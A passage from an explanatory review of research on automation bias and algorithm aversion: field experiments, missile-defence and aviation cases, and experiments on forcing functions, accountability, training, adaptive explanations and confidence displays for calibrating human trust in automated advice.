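The most direct evidence on how overrides affect profit comes from a randomised experiment at a car parts retailer. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a tool that recommended which parts each store should stop stocking. Merchants could normally overrule it. For each part, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and let the merchants decide in the rest, so differences in profit couldn't simply reflect which stores the merchants chose.

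Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that a new product has only a short sales history for the tool to analyse, while a merchant may know that the cars the product fits are becoming more common. A general warning about the tool's errors would have encouraged overrides for both kinds of product. A better policy would let merchants override the tool for growing products and have them follow it for the others.

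The experiment varied who made the decision, not how much the merchants trusted the tool, so it shows what their overrides cost but not how many came from distrust.

### Call workers who caught wrong scores

People sometimes reject automated advice mainly when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that rated each family's risk from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the model for the risk of removal from home rated any child in the case 18 or above.

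The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

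The workers managed this without a warning about the fault, since nobody yet knew about it. They had heard what the caller said and could look at the records that the score was supposed to summarise, so they could notice when a score seemed too low for a family with a long history of reports. Most of the bail judges had much less information. They generally made their decisions from the risk report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything.

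The study's definition of a wrong score limits how far the result applies to other systems. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, whether or not it matched the child's real risk. Workers who rejected wrong scores may therefore have been agreeing with the score the tool should have displayed. The study is good evidence that people with access to the underlying records can catch faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a properly working model has misjudged a family.

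De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating adherence to the tool as trust in it. The tool estimated only the risk of later events, such as a child's removal from home, while the workers also had to consider the details of the call and any recent investigation. A worker could believe the score and still decide that another visit wasn't needed.

People may also notice errors in one direction only. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too severe, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Their scepticism protected some defendants from excessive sentences but did not make the judges better at finding mistakes in general.

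The type of task may affect which error is more common. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as which part has failed, and algorithm aversion in prediction, where even the best forecast is often wrong. The studies of bail, hiring and stocking all concern predictions, so they may overstate how often a pilot or plant operator would reject good advice about a fault that has already happened.

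### Organisations that taught different levels of trust

The US Army and Navy have taught operators to place different degrees of trust in similar missile-defence systems. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input while an operator watches and can intervene.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Kahn and colleagues conclude that this training, together with Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target.

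The Navy gave people a larger role. On AEGIS, several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction.

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a ship equipped with the AEGIS combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship the year before.

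The evidence that distrust caused the Vincennes shootdown is thin, which weakens any contrast with the Patriot incidents as examples of harm from trust. The crew seem not to have recognised what the system displayed, which is different from reading it and disbelieving it. The manual that warned sailors about faulty equipment also came out three years after the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of how the Navy had trained this crew.

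The manual shows why it can be dangerous to teach people to doubt a system without considering what they will do instead. Under the manual, sailors were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not return the correct identification signal and time was short. A Patriot crew who doubted a hostile classification could hold fire and spare the aircraft, but an AEGIS crew who doubted the identification equipment might discount a signal that an aircraft was friendly and shoot it down.

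Kahn and colleagues compare the two main airliner makers. Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from making certain dangerous manoeuvres, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them override the limits. Both makers have strong safety records, and Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if the company applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. The approaches differ more in how much authority pilots have than in how much pilots trust the automation, since a Boeing pilot can fully trust a warning system and still be able to overrule it.

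Cases like these can show that accidents happen under either policy and help explain how, but they can't establish which policy is safer. Kahn and colleagues describe three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot and one mistaken shootdown involving AEGIS. If the two systems were equally dangerous and equally used, four incidents would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 62% of the time. The systems also had different crews and missions, and the accidents happened fifteen years apart. A fair comparison would require counting how often each crew followed or rejected the system, including when nothing went wrong.

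## Can people be made to check more without trusting less?

Several remedies have led people to accept wrong advice less often without clearly lowering their trust. But few experiments measured how much correct advice people rejected as a result, and the best-known remedy also seems to have reduced the benefit of correct advice.

Lowering trust increases checking by making people overestimate how often the system fails. An organisation could instead make checks easier, or hold operators responsible for missed failures, which raises the harm they personally face. Under the simple model of checking, people who believe failures are four times as frequent as they are should check twice as often, and so should people whose checks take a quarter of the effort. But people with easier checks still judge the system accurately, so they have no new reason to reject its correct outputs.

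### Thinking before accepting advice

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with a simulated AI that gave advice about food. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three-quarters of the questions. In the ordinary versions, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the forcing versions, participants had to make a decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button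 before they saw the suggestion.

The table shows how well participants chose which ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | AI, ordinary versions | AI, forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
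| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong advice, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy overall. The last row shows a possible reason. When the AI was right, participants got about five fewer right answers per 100 questions, and there were three times as many of these questions as ones where the AI was wrong. This drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same reactions would gain 1.9 right answers per 100 questions and lose 4.5.

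Participants' average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without it, which is not a clear difference. Among people who said they enjoyed demanding thought less than most, trust was 3.93 with or without forcing, but with forcing they were right 26% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 9%. People can therefore catch more errors without trusting the system less. However, by the same calculation as before, this group was right only about 50% of the time when the AI was right, down from 57%, so unchanged trust doesn't guarantee that people will keep accepting good advice.

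Among people who were keener on hard thinking, forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77% to 57%, and their trust fell too. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps this group and could widen the gap between the two groups. But the others' rate also fell, from 50% to 37%. That drop could be due to chance, but it is not much smaller, so the groups may not differ in how much forcing helps them.

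Participants found the forcing versions more complex, though not more mentally demanding. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so users may resist the designs that best protect them from its errors. Forcing can also take up the time the AI was meant to save. None of the three forcing versions clearly outperformed the others, so the experiment gives little guidance on whether people should decide first, wait or ask.

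Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who didn't enjoy demanding thought. In the study by Bo and colleagues described earlier, people rejected much more good advice about the contents of jars when they had to finish the AI's calculation themselves.

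Forcing people to think for themselves may also reduce their use of an AI without improving their work. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply with AI help. Those who had to write their own reply first used less of the AI's text, but this did not prevent the harm from the AI's false statements. The paper recommends requiring this kind of thinking only when the AI lacks high confidence.

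### Making checks easier

An explanation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often made users more accepting of a system without improving their decisions. They recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the answer independently.

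When a quick check gives a clear answer, as in the spacecraft simulation, more checking should reduce over-reliance without raising under-reliance. But a judge making a bail decision may check for a long time and still have to guess.

### Holding people accountable

Accountability can make people check more by giving them a personal stake in finding errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, in which participants who were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer commission and omission errors than those accountable only for a tracking task or for nothing. Few remedies have reduced omission errors.

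Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professionals already feel accountable and an experimenter's instruction adds little.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that, in experiments with students and commercial pilots, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. It is also much harder for an organisation to make staff feel responsible than to assign them responsibility.

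The effect also depends on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that if operators must justify every departure from a system's recommendation, disagreeing becomes burdensome and the system's output becomes the default. Operators can then avoid trouble by following wrong advice. Requiring them to justify every acceptance instead could encourage them to reject right advice. Holding operators accountable for the accuracy of the final decision, whether or not it matches the system's, avoids both incentives, but the organisation must then find out which decisions were right.

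### Teaching people about automation bias

Telling people about automation bias has reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two experiments in which students did a simulated flight task. They had to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when the gauges or map required a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

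The first experiment compared 40 students who had the aid with 40 who didn't. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it, and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to 83 of the other 88 events, compared with 72 for students without the aid, so the aid improved performance overall.

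Students who had the aid already underestimated it, thinking it announced events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for each was 94%. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often also followed fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44), though this may be because students who followed a wrong instruction didn't notice it was wrong. The students who had the aid let it replace their own monitoring even though they underestimated it, so it is unclear how much lowering their trust further would have helped.

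The second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

Students who learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must verify followed 3.31, and those told they could verify followed 3.84. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a clear difference. Students made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and none of the remedies significantly reduced that number.

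The difference probably arises because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where it can remind a trained student to look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts a check, so the student has to keep monitoring while doing other work. The planted misses in the spacecraft simulation did make people look more while the alarm was silent. Seeing the aid miss something may therefore prepare people better to avoid omission errors than hearing about such misses.

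Skitka doesn't report how training affected students' responses to correct instructions. Under-reliance seems unlikely to have risen, because one look at an accurate gauge would have shown that an instruction was correct. But checking could have slowed responses or disrupted the tracking task. Even after training, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Medical schools have begun to try similar training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on diagnostic reasoning with a chatbot. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had all had AI training, and the trial compared those who received some wrong recommendations with those who received error-free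 ones. It can measure how much wrong advice harms trained physicians, but without an untrained group it can't measure how much the training protects them.

### Responding to each user's trust

A system could give people reasons for doubt only when their trust is high, instead of lowering everyone's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with doctors making diagnoses and laypeople answering science questions. They followed the procedure of their preliminary study, and participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every question.

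When a user's trust was below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation, a few sentences giving reasons for its choice. In a separate experiment, when trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, one or two reasons why its choice might be wrong. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention symptoms that pointed to another disease.

The researchers tested each remedy in three settings: doctors with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, laypeople with a similar AI, and laypeople with an overconfident AI. Each group had 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The table gives the range of results across the three settings, relative to people who never saw explanations. It covers only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's and trust was in the range that triggered the explanation.

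| Remedy | Error it was meant to reduce | Fall in that error | Fall in over-reliance and under-reliance combined | Rise in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanations when trust was low | Under-reliance | 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanations when trust was high | Over-reliance | 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The combined measure adds the two error rates, so its fall shows that people didn't just exchange one error for the other. Using both remedies in the same session worked better than either alone.

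The researchers also showed another group counter-explanations on every question, however much they trusted the AI, and the benefits were smaller. With the overconfident AI, highly trusting people in this group did worse on every measure than people who never saw a counter-explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. Constant supporting explanations also made doctors' final decisions less accurate in some cases.

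Reasons for doubt that helped highly trusting users became less useful, and in one setting harmful, when everyone saw them on every question. This is some of the most direct evidence against making everyone doubt a system all the time. A permanent warning could fail in the same way, even if each person would benefit from seeing it occasionally.

A shorter experiment tested pauses on laypeople using the well-calibrated AI. When trust was above 8, users had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's choice before they could decide, which reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, users saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's choice appeared, which didn't help. The message was also misleading because the AI did no extra processing, so it is open to the same objection as a false reliability figure.

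Users who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the improvement may have come from the wait. The failure of the "AI is thinking" message doesn't settle this, because its delay came before the advice and gave users nothing to consider.

A last experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, to give supporting explanations when participants' trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Across both trust ranges, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. Each of the two groups had 30 laypeople, and no participant saw explanations all the time.

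Besides the small groups, another reason for caution is that Srinivasan and Thomason chose which moments to compare by users' trust ratings, and an explanation can change the next rating. For instance, if counter-explanations make discerning users less trusting, the users whose ratings stay above 8 will be more credulous than the high-trust users in the comparison group, and constant counter-explanations might look worse than they are. Comparing all of each group's decisions avoids this problem. By that measure, adapting the explanations still helped in almost all cases, but by less.

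The method also depends on users reporting their trust after every decision, which few workplaces would tolerate. The researchers tried instead to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and other records of the session. The best of five methods had a correlation of 0.51 with the users' ratings, and none scored above 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 for detecting either high or low trust. A method that found half of the high-trust moments, with half of its detections wrong, would score 0.5. It would leave many overtrusting users without a counter-explanation and give one to users who might already doubt the AI too much.

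A high trust rating isn't always overtrust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. With a 95% accurate AI, most users might reasonably rate their trust above 8. The AI would then show counter-explanations almost constantly, a policy that worked less well.

### Showing where the system is weak

A system can measure its own confidence more easily than it can measure its users' trust. A confidence display shows users how likely each output is to be right, so they can check the low-confidence outputs and accept the high-confidence ones. An accurate display doesn't require users to trust the whole system less, and neither do hedges that track a chatbot's errors.

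The simulated AI from the science questions shows how much an accurate display could help. Its stated confidence was equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time. Someone who always followed this AI would be right about 72% of the time. If they followed it only when its confidence was above 67%, and otherwise kept their own answer, they would be right about 76% of the time. With the overconfident AI, the same strategy would make them right only 69% of the time, barely better than working alone.

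People don't automatically use displays of an AI's confidence well. The doctors and laypeople in these experiments saw the AI's confidence on every question and still relied on the AI too much or too little. In the food experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

Qazi and colleagues' follow-up trial is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six patient cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of these. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

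Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The result is promising for professionals using a recent model, but the score combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether under-reliance rose. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so general caution would also have helped. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case-by-case ratings. Other language models may detect planted errors more easily than the mistakes they tend to share with ChatGPT.

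Alarms can show their confidence too. A likelihood alarm has more than one level, such as an amber light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. The fault detector from the earlier examples could use both its low and its high threshold. Over a million cases, it would give these signals:

| Signal | Real faults | False alarms | Chance that the signal is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (above the high threshold) | 939 | 940 | 1 in 2 |
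| Amber (between the thresholds) | 51 | 9,050 | About 1 in 180 |
| No light | 10 missed | – | – |

An operator could respond to every red light immediately and check amber ones when there was time. This would lower trust only in the less reliable signals. Even if operators ignored every amber light, they would find as many faults as with the high threshold alone. But frequent amber lights could make them slower to notice red ones, as when a reliable alarm sounds the same as an unreliable one. Grading the lights also wouldn't help operators find the ten faults that trigger no light, so it can't replace routine checks to prevent omission errors.

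### Prompting questions and showing counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to build reflection into a system. A reflection machine shows users questions about a recommendation, such as why the system might have made it, what else could explain the evidence and what the system might have overlooked. A defeater is a signal that gives users a reason to doubt a particular output. An undercutting defeater gives them a reason to doubt the data behind it, such as a warning that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as a blood test that fits another disease.

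Their case for these tools is mostly theoretical. They cite research suggesting that reflection tools can strengthen critical thinking, but no measurements of how either tool affects how often people accept wrong and right advice. The closest test of a rebutting defeater is Srinivasan and Thomason's study of counter-explanations, which also give reasons against the AI's choice. Those results suggest that showing defeaters selectively could reduce over-reliance, and that users may stop paying attention if defeaters appear with every output.

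Jovchevski and colleagues warn that too many defeaters could overload users or become a formality, and that required conversations with a reflection machine could turn into box-ticking. They suggest making the questions less predictable and adapting them to the user's answers. This would make the tool harder to ignore but would take more time. They accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people must make within seconds.

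Another objection is that users might defer to the reflection machine just as they defer to the original system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the machine asks questions instead of stating facts, so users have less to defer to. But a question can still point toward an answer. A doctor who has correctly accepted a diagnosis may abandon it after the machine asks whether they have considered another disease. A fair test would therefore include cases where the system was right and count how often the questions led people to reject its answer.
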